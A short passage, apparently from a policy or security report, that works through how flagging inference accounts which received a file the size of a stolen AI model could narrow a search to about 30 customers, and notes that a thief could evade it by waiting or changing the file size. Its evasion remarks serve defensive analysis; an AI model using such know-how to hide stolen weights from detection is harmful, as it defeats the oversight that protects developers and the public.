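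Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 inference accounts received a file about the size of the stolen model in the month after the theft. Applying a flag with a 3 percent false alarm rate to only those accounts would pick out about 30 honest customers instead of 3,000. A small team could investigate those 30 in a few weeks. A thief could escape this search by waiting a few months or changing the file's size. The developer would also have to tell the providers about the theft promptly, and it might prefer to keep the theft quiet.
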